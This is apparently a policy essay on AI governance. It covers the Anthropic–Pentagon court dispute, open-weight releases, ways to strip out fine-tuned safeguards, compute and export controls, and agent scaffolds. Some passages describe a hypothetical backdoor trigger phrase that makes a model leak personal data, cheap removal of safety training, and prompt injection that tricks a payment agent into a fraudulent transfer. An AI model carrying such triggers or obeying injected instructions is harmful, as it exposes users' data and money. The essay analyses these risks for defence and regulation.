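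These are good reasons to buy from someone else, but the Pentagon could have done that without calling Anthropic a security risk. Its lawyers said ordinary purchasing powers would not cover cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael had never raised this problem in his memo and that existing rules seemed to address it. The D.C. Circuit, however, allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

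### Updates

Lin considered the risk from new versions manageable because the Pentagon tested each model and decided when to install it. The government gave her no evidence that these tests would miss a change Anthropic had made. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

The D.C. Circuit's majority reasoned that even if Anthropic could not change an installed copy, it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber". At the hearing in May, Katsas had argued that it hardly mattered whether the concern was the current model or the one the military would need in three months. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* also quotes him telling Anthropic's lawyer to forget "the concern about the kill switch", because the model would still be unpredictable.

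Both courts have a point. Anthropic had no power over the installed copy of Claude but a great deal of influence over the next version. The Pentagon could reject that version but could not make a better Claude itself.

Testing reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. Alder's developer had tested its model too, and nobody noticed that a particular phrase made it disclose personal details. Military testers could miss a similar trigger in Claude or in a competitor's model, especially if somebody had hidden it on purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas, called Claude "a fundamental black box". That is a reason to test every vendor's updates thoroughly, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

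### Trust and retaliation

The government said it acted because it no longer trusted Anthropic. Its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Lin found that once the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its rivals', trust was the only remaining factor specific to Anthropic. She concluded that the government had lost that trust largely because the company criticised it in public, and that the punishment violated the First Amendment.

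Some of her evidence came from the government's conduct. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he called it a danger. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

The D.C. Circuit's majority reached the opposite conclusion about motive, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused to sign, not because of its speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025 and acted against it only when negotiations failed. Henderson did not reach the question of motive because she thought the statute gave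 Hegseth no authority.

The different wording of the statutes cannot explain this disagreement. It may have arisen partly because Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which went far beyond removing Claude from military systems. The government admitted that no statute authorised the order to contractors.

The majority's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's general advocacy did not provoke the Pentagon. It is weaker evidence about the effect of Amodei's statement of 26 February, which was both a refusal to sign and a public criticism. Michael's memo is more relevant there, because in it he attributed the increased risk to Anthropic dealing with the department "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin's finding that speech was part of the motive is therefore more convincing, even if the Pentagon would also have wanted to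 replace a vendor that refused quietly.

The courts also differed on procedure. Lin held that the Pentagon should have given Anthropic a hearing before acting, since the company could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. The D.C. Circuit thought the need for speed justified a hearing afterwards. It considered any error in the notice harmless because Hegseth later read Anthropic's objections and rejected them in June.

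### Where the case stands

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

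The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Observers also expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling, so neither decision is likely to be final.

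### OpenAI's safety layer

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In a memo to his staff, which The Information published and Lin's order describes, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater". He had just lost the business to a competitor, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight.

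How well such a layer works depends on who runs it. If OpenAI ran the model and the filters on its own servers, it could enforce its limits itself instead of trusting the Pentagon to follow them. If the Pentagon ran the same filters on its own machines, its engineers could loosen or remove them, and OpenAI might never know.

Hosting would not solve everything, because a request to match names with phone numbers may look the same whether the people listed are foreign soldiers or American protesters. The filter would need information about where the data came from and what the user planned to do with it, and a military customer may be unwilling to share either with a company.

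An effective layer also gives the vendor the power that Michael feared Anthropic had. A company that can block a forbidden request during an operation can also block a permitted one by mistake. A military that wants to be sure its software will keep working therefore has good reason to run the model itself, and Anthropic's arrangement gave the Pentagon more independence in that respect than a hosted service would have.

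### What a usage term is worth

Anthropic's two limits were, in Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit". If the Pentagon had broken one, Anthropic could have complained, gone to court or refused to supply the next version, but only if it found out. Suppose a customer stands to gain G from a breach, and the developer has a probability p of discovering it. A penalty L deters a customer that cares only about its own gain if:

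p × L > G

If the developer discovers one breach in 50, the penalty must be more than 50 times the customer's gain from a breach to deter it. Few contracts include a penalty that large, and a developer would struggle to impose one on its own government.

Most officials don't calculate this way, though. Military lawyers read contracts, and a contractor that has agreed to a usage policy may refuse to build a system that violates it. The Pentagon was also determined to remove the two limits, which suggests that it expected them to constrain somebody. It may have objected mainly on principle, since Hegseth insisted that companies should have no say over lawful operations, but it probably wouldn't have negotiated for months over a term that everyone planned to ignore.

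A developer without access to the records has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and questions to its partners. The Venezuelan episode gave other vendors a reason not to ask such questions. An Anthropic executive asked how a contractor had used Claude, and Michael cited the question as evidence that the company was a threat.

An independent inspector with a security clearance could make the terms much easier to enforce. Claude Gov already gave prompts risk scores that stayed with the customer. An inspector could examine those scores and a sample of the prompts behind them, then report whether the customer had kept to the agreed limits. The developer would get no secret information and no way to stop the model. The Pentagon would have to agree to this, or Congress would have to require it.

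## Published weights and the controls that remain

Anthropic had some leverage over the Pentagon because it was a single, known customer that wanted future versions of Claude. A developer that publishes its weights has no such leverage over the people who use them, because anyone can download the file and the developer usually never learns who did.

### What the developer gives up

Suppose Alder's developer puts the weights on a public download site, and only then does the researcher discover the phrase that makes Alder disclose personal details. The developer has little power over the downloaded copies:

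- Observe. It can see how often people downloaded the file, but not their prompts or Alder's answers.
- Change. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.
- Refuse. Its licence can forbid certain uses, but nothing in the file enforces the licence.
- Stop. It can close its own app, while every other copy keeps running.
- Recall. It can delete the file from the download page, which does nothing about the copies people already have.

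The developer also loses track of the modified versions of Alder. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that people fine-tune published models, merge them with others, compress them, build agents on them and upload the results for others to alter. The developer's safety tests covered only the original. By the time the researcher finds the phrase, there may be hundreds of modified versions under other names, and releasing a corrected Alder does not fix them.

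Open-source software projects have a routine for this situation. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, explains that Drupal's security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then tells site owners to upgrade. Alder's developer could do the same, and careful users would benefit. But the announcement would alert attackers to the flaw, and retraining a model is slower and less certain to work than correcting a line of code.

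### Safeguards that someone can train away

As with the Pentagon's copy of Claude, a downloaded model keeps only the safeguards in its weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them. Toh and Jain cite experiments in which researchers removed safety training for a few hundred dollars or less. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for how well safeguards withstand such changes, notes that even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can unintentionally destabilise them. It adds that developers often test only the original model, which can make the safeguards look more durable than they are.

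Refusal training is fragile because it mostly suppresses an ability that the model still has, and a little further training undoes the suppression. Some researchers have therefore tried to prevent models from acquiring the dangerous knowledge at all.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full collection of text. For the others, they first removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

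Their filter had two stages. A program searched every document for terms from a list of suspicious words and let through those with too few matches, which were more than 90 percent of the documents. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove, using less than 1 percent as much computation as the training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the program had flagged, about 8 to 9 percent of the total.

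O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent, when guessing should score 25, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder test in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that test, and they showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

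The researchers then attacked their own models. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on harmless text | Holds | Soon fails |
| Further training on the biology in question | Substantial resistance for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Fails far sooner |
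| Placing the answer in the prompt | Fails | Helps |
| Further training and placing the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

Filtering resisted further training more than ten times as long as the earlier methods. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the models' original training text, and the attack took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good text. The harmless dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and text that is actually useful for weapons would be harder to get. Filtering should therefore hinder an amateur much more than a government, which can employ biologists to write the missing material.

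It is less clear how much it matters that a filtered model can use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search tool could read the same documents without the model. On the blog antirez, a programmer goes further and considers a model's lack of training in a field a strong protection, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The experiment doesn't refute that, because its models only had to pick one fact out of a short summary, which is much easier than turning hundreds of papers into a working plan.

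The method also seems to work only for precise facts that appear in few documents, not for general tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can produce without any particular knowledge. Cybersecurity would be difficult too, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming. The researchers also tried teaching the filtered models false biology, but this didn't help and often raised their scores. The models in the study were small, had no training as chat assistants and were weaker than other open models of their size, so the result may not carry over to a model like Kimi K3.

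Later work still studies defences that developers add to a model after its main training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why these defences erode when an attacker continues training the model, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tries to strengthen them by simulating more attacks in advance. A regulator should therefore be wary if a developer calls its model "tamper-resistant" without saying how much further training the safeguards withstood, and on what text.

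### The decision to publish

The best time for a regulator to act is before publication, while the developer still has all five powers. A regulator could require safety tests at that stage, and testers should include a version of the model that they have deliberately retrained, because somebody will retrain the model after it is published. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-sharing company GitHub, suggested fine-tuning a model to bring out its worst behaviour before release, and also recommended releasing models in stages.

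Toh and Jain want a firmer rule. They would sort AI systems into three tiers by capability, autonomy, field of use and demonstrated safety. Models for teaching could have open weights, but nobody could publish the weights of a frontier model. Independent bodies would set the boundaries, ideally with an international standards organisation.

Without such an agreement, each government can bind only its own developers. An American rule could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, but a Chinese rule could have. Sharma reports that Beijing is considering export controls on the weights of its companies' most advanced models. In the United States, a rule against publication would also face the First Amendment questions that Vagle and others have raised.

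### Download sites and hosting companies

Most people get published weights from a few large sites, of which Hugging Face is the best known. The Drupal founder's essay explains that such a site decides what to show about a model's origin, which security checks to run on uploaded files and whether to restrict access to them. It can also remove a model. Partnership on AI gives the example of models adapted to make intimate images of people without their consent, which a site can ban under its content rules.

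Removing a model from a public site makes it harder to find, which offers some protection against casual misuse. But people who already have the file can still share it elsewhere. The site also has to recognise a banned model when someone uploads it again in slightly altered form, which is difficult because, according to Toh and Jain, public sites now host millions of models.

Many people use a published model through a company that runs it for them instead of downloading it. This company has nearly all the powers of a developer that hosts its own model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) therefore recommends that policymakers pay more attention to firms that provide access. These firms may serve a large number of people. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of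 traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who shop around, so the share elsewhere may be quite different, and its figures exclude people who run models at home.

Governments and developers have both noticed that hosts matter. Sharma reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. This gives Moonshot some influence over large, visible companies it could sue, but almost none over a person with a copy on a private server.

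### How much memory a model needs

Someone who wants to avoid hosting companies needs a machine with enough memory for the weights. The formula from the beginning, parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8, gives very different results for a large model and a small one at 4 bits:

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 GB

8,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 GB

| Model | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | What can hold it | Would a rule for cloud companies affect the user? |
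|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop | No |
| Alder, 70 billion | 35 GB | A powerful desktop computer | Seldom |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Seven data-centre chips with 80 GB each | Yes, unless the user owns such machines |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | Eighteen such chips | Yes, unless the user owns such machines |

These memory figures are minimums, because long prompts and simultaneous users need more. A user who can wait longer for output can use cheaper, slower memory. But a start-up or criminal group that wants to run a trillion-parameter model at a useful speed will usually rent the machines, so a rule requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identity would affect them. It wouldn't affect a government or large company with its own data centre, or anyone who needs only a small model.

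Small models are also improving. If developers halved the memory needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 500 GB today would fit in 4 GB after seven years. That rate is an assumption, but any steady improvement gradually lets more abilities run on hardware that a cloud rule doesn't cover.

A cloud company that rents out bare machines knows who pays and how many chips they use. Unlike a company that runs the model itself, it may not know which model its customers have loaded or what they ask it. The Biden administration proposed making cloud companies report on certain foreign customers, but the rules never took effect.

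### Controls at the moment of use

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys more broadly what a regulator could do when someone runs a model, rather than when a developer trains it. The paper classifies twenty mechanisms for monitoring use, verifying what is running and enforcing limits, and rates how close each is to practical use. Fifteen already have a commercial technical basis at a major provider.

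This number is less encouraging than it sounds. A mechanism gets the top rating if some provider uses the underlying technology, even if it isn't yet reliable enough for a regulator. Ansari assigned the ratings, and a second person checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. Ansari also assumed that the company running the model cooperates and that the user has at most moderate skill, and found no mechanism adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

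For published weights, the paper's most useful distinction is between controls inside a model and controls around it. Fine-tuning removes the controls inside the model, but the controls around it can survive. If someone trains Alder to stop refusing and then runs it through a hosting company, the company can still limit the number of requests, read its logs and close the account. If the same person runs it on a desktop computer, no company can do any of this. Ansari therefore treats local use as a gap in what the mechanisms cover.

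Identity checks are harder to apply to ordinary use of a model than to training. Proposals to make cloud companies verify their customers were designed for training, where a few large customers book many machines for a long time. Ordinary use consists of vast numbers of small requests, many sent by other programs. Inspecting those requests also intrudes much further on privacy than recording that a company trained a model.

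### Where export controls can still work

Khawam argues that export controls need the right chokepoints. A chip manufacturer, for example, knows its buyer and can apply for a licence, then hold back the shipment until the government approves it. Nobody is in that position when a stranger abroad copies a file from a public website, and US export rules generally don't cover published information.

A government could still try to require developers to get a licence before publishing weights. Just Security argues that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights, which would destroy the open access that makes such models valuable. A licence requirement would also do little about domestic misuse.

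Once a model's weights are published, the remaining control is over the hardware. A country with few advanced chips can download Kimi K3 but can't offer it to millions of people, and will have trouble training a successor. According to American Action Forum, US export controls have expanded from chips and chipmaking equipment to remote cloud computing. The legal basis for the cloud controls is doubtful, as it was for the order against Fable 5.

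Critics doubt that chip controls work well either. Lawfare's essay calls them a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening rules. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) blames more efficient algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market, and recommends combining several layers of control. Schiffer's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.

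The narrowing gap is weaker evidence than the critics suggest, since it might have narrowed faster without the controls. But even a perfectly enforced chip rule would mainly affect large models and future ones, and would do nothing about a 4-gigabyte model file already on a laptop.

Governments can also decide which models they use. According to Sharma, a true ban on downloads may not be lawful in the United States, and every restriction Congress has enacted applies to government purchasing. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Such an order can work even though copies of the models are public, because the Pentagon can search its own computers.

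### Italy and DeepSeek

Italy's action against DeepSeek in January 2025 shows what a regulator can achieve against a company that has published its weights. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January as a free app and as downloadable weights. The Italian data protection authority asked what personal data the app collected and whether it stored the data in China. The companies behind DeepSeek answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

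The weights stayed online, but the full R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes about 336 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so few Italians could run it at home. DeepSeek had also published much smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers, including one with 8 billion parameters that fits in about 4 GB. Other companies could also host the full model, and Microsoft added it to its cloud service that week.

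This hardly mattered for the authority's purpose. The authority was worried about personal data going to DeepSeek, and someone who runs the model on a laptop sends DeepSeek nothing. An Italian company could have solved that problem by switching from the app to a local copy.

The same order would have been nearly useless against a danger in the model itself. If R1 had been able to help someone make a weapon, removing the app would have inconvenienced ordinary users but left the download available to anyone determined to find it. DeepSeek's reply also shows that a national regulator may be able to demand little from a foreign developer, even one that still runs a service.

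### The case for publishing

The loss of control that worries regulators is also the main reason to use published weights. A hospital can summarise patients' records on its own machines without sending them to anyone. A company can keep using the version that works for it, whereas a developer hosting the model might withdraw or alter that version. A business that had built its product on downloaded weights would not have lost its model overnight the way Fable 5's customers did in June.

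Publishing weights also helps research. O'Brien and colleagues could test whether dangerous knowledge was really missing from their models only by retraining them, and they published the models so that others could look for weaknesses. An outside auditor with Alder's weights could search for trigger phrases for as long as they wanted, without asking the developer's permission or risking a suspended account. Toh and Jain oppose publishing frontier models, but they credit open weights with helping people adapt models to neglected languages and with spreading economic value beyond the largest firms.

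In July 2026 more than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, defended open models in a public letter. The letter, as quoted by Willison (2026), places these models in "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies". antirez makes a serious security argument that volunteers who maintain open-source software can't find all the bugs they could unless a company admits them to a special programme, while well-motivated attackers will get hold of strong models anyway.

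Published weights provide only limited independence. Sharma argues that countries which adopt Chinese models come to depend on the next release, and often on Chinese chips, cloud services and training. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, add that a model does little to broaden access if it costs too much to run, and that most people can't afford to run one with a trillion parameters.

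Anthropic did not sign the letter, but Amodei agreed that open models can expand access, competition and customers' control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He denied that they necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders. Instead of a ban, he proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from weaker open competitors, so his proposals deserve careful scrutiny, though the tests would apply to Anthropic too. Tech Policy Press similarly calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk.

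### Added risk

Both sides mostly agree that a release should be judged by how much risk it adds beyond what already exists. Bateman and colleagues, a group with members from AI companies, universities and civil society, endorsed this approach in 2024 and found no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly shouldn't have. The Drupal founder's essay sets two conditions for blocking a release. The model would have to make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and blocking it would have to reduce the danger meaningfully, which it wouldn't if a similar model were available from another country. In July 2026 the founder had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, but expected that one eventually would.

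These conditions are sensible, but much depends on what a new open model is compared with. A closed model may be equally capable but much less helpful to an attacker, because its filters block the request and its developer can close the account. Regulators should therefore compare the new model with the help an attacker can actually get without it. The baseline also shifts with each release. If every model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, none will seem to add much, although the total increase over several years may be large. Regulators should therefore compare a new model with those available at a fixed earlier date as well as with last month's.

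Harm can also be serious without being catastrophic. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites the Internet Watch Foundation's observation that people who generate sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because these run offline, where there is little moderation. This harm already exists, and it is easier to prevent on hosted services.

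The balance may also differ between fields. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. Amodei worries in Anthropic's July statement that defence will be much harder in biology, because an attacker with a capable model might work quickly while defences against a new virus take years. He says testing should settle such questions before a model is released.

### How far behind are published models?

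The best published models are probably about half a year behind the best closed ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* put the gap at around six months in August 2026 and said it had been stable for several years. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates of six to twelve months. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, described the best open models in March 2026 as about 15 percent behind in performance and on course to close the gap. More recently, Sharma said that Kimi K3 is within one generation of the American leaders, which is compatible with six months because new generations now arrive so often.

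A percentage on a set of tests can't be converted into months, and the gap in a particular field can be much larger or smaller than the average. The estimates also compare only publicly known models. Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so the gap to those models must be larger.

Astral Codex Ten describes the delay as a warning period. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, governments should expect a model that anyone can download to have it roughly six months later. Software companies could use that time to fix many of the flaws that such a model can find, but six months is far too short to prepare the defences Amodei has in mind against a new virus.

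## Tools, permissions and systems built on a model

A model can't do any work until somebody builds a system around it, no matter who holds its weights. A scaffold is the software that carries out the model's commands and puts the results into its next prompt. Whoever sets up the scaffold decides what instructions the model gets, which tools and data it can use, how much computing time it can use and what it may do without approval. All of these can change while the weights stay the same.

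### From drafting emails to paying invoices

Suppose a small wholesaler uses Alder to answer emails from its suppliers. At first Alder only writes drafts, and an employee checks and sends them. A few months later, the owner lets Alder send emails and pay invoices by itself.

| | Drafts for approval | Sends and pays |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Alder | Alder, unchanged |
| Instructions | "Draft a reply" | "Deal with suppliers and pay what is due" |
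| Tools | Read an email, save a draft | Also send emails and make payments |
| Data | The email and earlier messages | Also invoices and the bank balance |
| Computing time | One answer per email | Many steps per task |
| Permissions | None outside the company | Write in the company's name and spend its money |

A fraudster then poses as a regular supplier, says the supplier has changed banks and asks for $18,000. In the drafting system, Alder might write a reply promising to pay, but the employee could find the request odd and call the supplier. In the paying system, the system may send the money before anyone reads the email. The fraudster could also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in the email for the model to follow as if they came from its user.

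Several parties could have prevented the loss:

- The wholesaler could have required a person's approval for payments to a new account, or kept payments out of the system.
- The company that built the email product could have made that approval the default.
- Alder's developer could have trained the model to be suspicious of changed bank details, though it had no way to know which account was the right one.
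- The bank could have checked the name on the account or delayed a first payment to it.

The wholesaler had the simplest remedy, but small firms often don't know they need one, so the product's default settings matter a great deal.

A spending limit helps even when the model has been fooled:

maximum loss = daily limit × days until someone notices

With a limit of $2,000 a day and a weekly review of the records, the wholesaler could lose at most $14,000 before someone noticed, and the system could not have paid the $18,000 in a single payment. The limit works only if the payment software enforces it. If it is just a line in Alder's instructions, enforcement depends on the model that the fraudster is trying to mislead.

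OpenAI's own payment system is close to the cautious version. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a way for the company's agents to pay without seeing the user's card details, with a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects to let users delegate more over time, which it could do by changing permissions, without training a new model.

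*Back to the Future*, by two identity specialists at NIST, the US standards agency, warns that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Criminals already exploit this habit by flooding someone with login notifications until they accept one. If the wholesaler pays 60 invoices a day and two of them go to new accounts, asking the employee about only those two is probably safer than asking about all 60.

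### Gains that don't come from the model

A scaffold can also make a model more capable. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of improvement that don't depend on a better base model.

Inference gain comes from using more computing power at run time. A model can reason for longer, or make many attempts and combine the results. With one such technique, a Qwen model with four billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

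The effect on a safety test can be large, because repeated attempts add up, as they do against a filter. If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a certain software flaw on each independent attempt, testers who try ten times have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who tries 3,000 times has a 95 percent chance. The attacker also needs to recognise which attempt worked, and a tool that runs the code can show this.

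Goemans and colleagues use the term "systems gain" for what a model gains from added tools and other software. Their main example is Google's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Outside teams, some with few resources, have since built systems that help find vulnerabilities automatically. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it for spying. Designing a good scaffold takes skill, but others can freely copy the design once it is known.

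Asset gain comes from things the developer doesn't have, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws or a government's weapons expertise. A military that runs a model on a classified network can combine it with files the developer has never seen. There is less evidence for this kind of gain. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would, but they admit that secrecy makes the gain from restricted assets very hard to estimate. Asset gain is also limited to the few organisations that hold such assets.

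A test before release measures a model with the tools, budget and data the testers had at the time. Users then try combinations nobody had thought of, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model. Goemans and colleagues therefore think testers should estimate what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for its absolute limit. They also want developers to test again after release as new methods appear. If future models keep learning while in use, their weights may also differ from those tested.

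A regulator could make such tests much more useful by requiring developers to report the tools, computing budget and number of attempts used. Without those details, a finding that the model could not do a task may only mean that the testers stopped early.

Goemans and colleagues raise the objection that the base model may still set the limit, since Big Sleep and many other striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They reply that even if only the best models have the most advanced abilities, cheaper models keep improving, which lets more people do dangerous things. They want rules for models to continue alongside other rules, such as those for systems and cloud companies.

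This is a good answer, though it concedes a lot. Anyone with a stronger model can also give it more computing time and tools, so the leading models will usually stay ahead. A small model that catches up on benchmarks may still fall behind on long, messy tasks. Nine of the paper's eleven contributors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if some responsibility moved to the companies that build on its models. But the paper's evidence is enough to support its recommendation that regulators look at systems as well as models.

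### Is safety a property of the model?

Engineers traditionally judge safety in a particular setting. A self-driving car may be safe on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with "upstream" work on the model itself, such as testing whether it will explain how to make a bomb.

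Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, you can't determine whether a model is safe by looking at the model alone. Their main example is a phishing email, which may tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The text is ordinary, and the danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to when it writes the email. The model could be sure of refusing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Disinformation raises a similar problem, because someone can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add misleading context afterwards.

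They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous links. They would also look back through an account's whole history for misuse.

The argument is strongest for abilities that are nearly always harmless. It is weaker for outputs and behaviour that would be harmful almost anywhere:

| Output or behaviour | Is it acceptable in some settings? | Where to put the main safeguard |
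|---|---|---|
| A persuasive email | Nearly always | Email scanners and account reviews |
| A flaw found in a program | Often | Filters, with fuller access for vetted defenders |
| An intimate image of an adult | With that person's consent | A general refusal may be worth its cost |
| Sexual abuse material involving children | Never | The model, with filters as well |
| Alder disclosing personal details after a trigger phrase | Almost never | The weights |

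Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of this, treating child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text as exceptions. They first included intimate images made without consent, but changed their minds because a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to block all intimate images, since losing them matters far less than losing email.

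Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements don't help in choosing between them. Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 2* draws a possible dividing line between generic abilities, such as writing, and abilities that are probably dangerous in themselves, such as deceiving users to achieve a goal. The ability to write a convincing liar is still useful to a novelist, but a model's tendency to lie to its own user is a defect in nearly any deployment, and the developer is the one who can train it out.

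Biology is harder to classify. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information about making pathogens was already online and that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping a terrorist. But developers have options between refusing all such requests and refusing none. Anthropic loosened a filter on Fable 5 that was almost as strict as a total refusal, without removing it, and O'Brien and colleagues instead kept dangerous knowledge out of their models.

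Agents weaken the phishing argument a little. A chatbot that writes one email has no access to the attachment, but an agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has the context to detect the scheme. A careful criminal can divide the work among several accounts or models so that each one lacks that context. But careless criminals are common, so training models to refuse the obvious cases is still worthwhile.

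The organisation around a system also matters. Terren (2025) argues in *Beyond Safe Models* that a technically sound model can do harm where incentives are bad, staff are unprepared or people can't challenge decisions. He contrasts a multinational that has lawyers and audits with a small HR company using an off-the-shelf tool. His example of a hiring system that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges supports the argument less well. He attributes the bias to past hiring decisions and poor oversight rather than a technical failure, but a system that has learned a bias from past decisions carries it into every company that uses it, and the developer could have tested for it.

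### What deployers and developers can each do

The company that puts a system to work knows what it is for, and this gives it powers that the developer lacks.

| | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Knows the task and whom it affects | Has to guess from prompts, if it sees any |
| Permissions | Decides which files, accounts and money the system can use | Can recommend safe settings |
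| Approval | Chooses which actions need a person, and which person | Can train the model to ask before acting |
| Records | Can log actions, approvals and what happened afterwards | Sees only what passes through its own servers |
| Faults | Sees its own incidents | May notice a pattern across many customers |
| Weights | Usually can't change or examine them | Can retrain the model for everyone |

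Another company often sits between the model's developer and the business using the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. One was HubSpot's Breeze, which runs on OpenAI's models and lets businesses build agents from templates. HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use Breeze, and those customers can't inspect the model. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically, for example when a record changes, can run without approval.

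Almost all the agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A fix or a mistake by one of those three developers could therefore affect many products at once.

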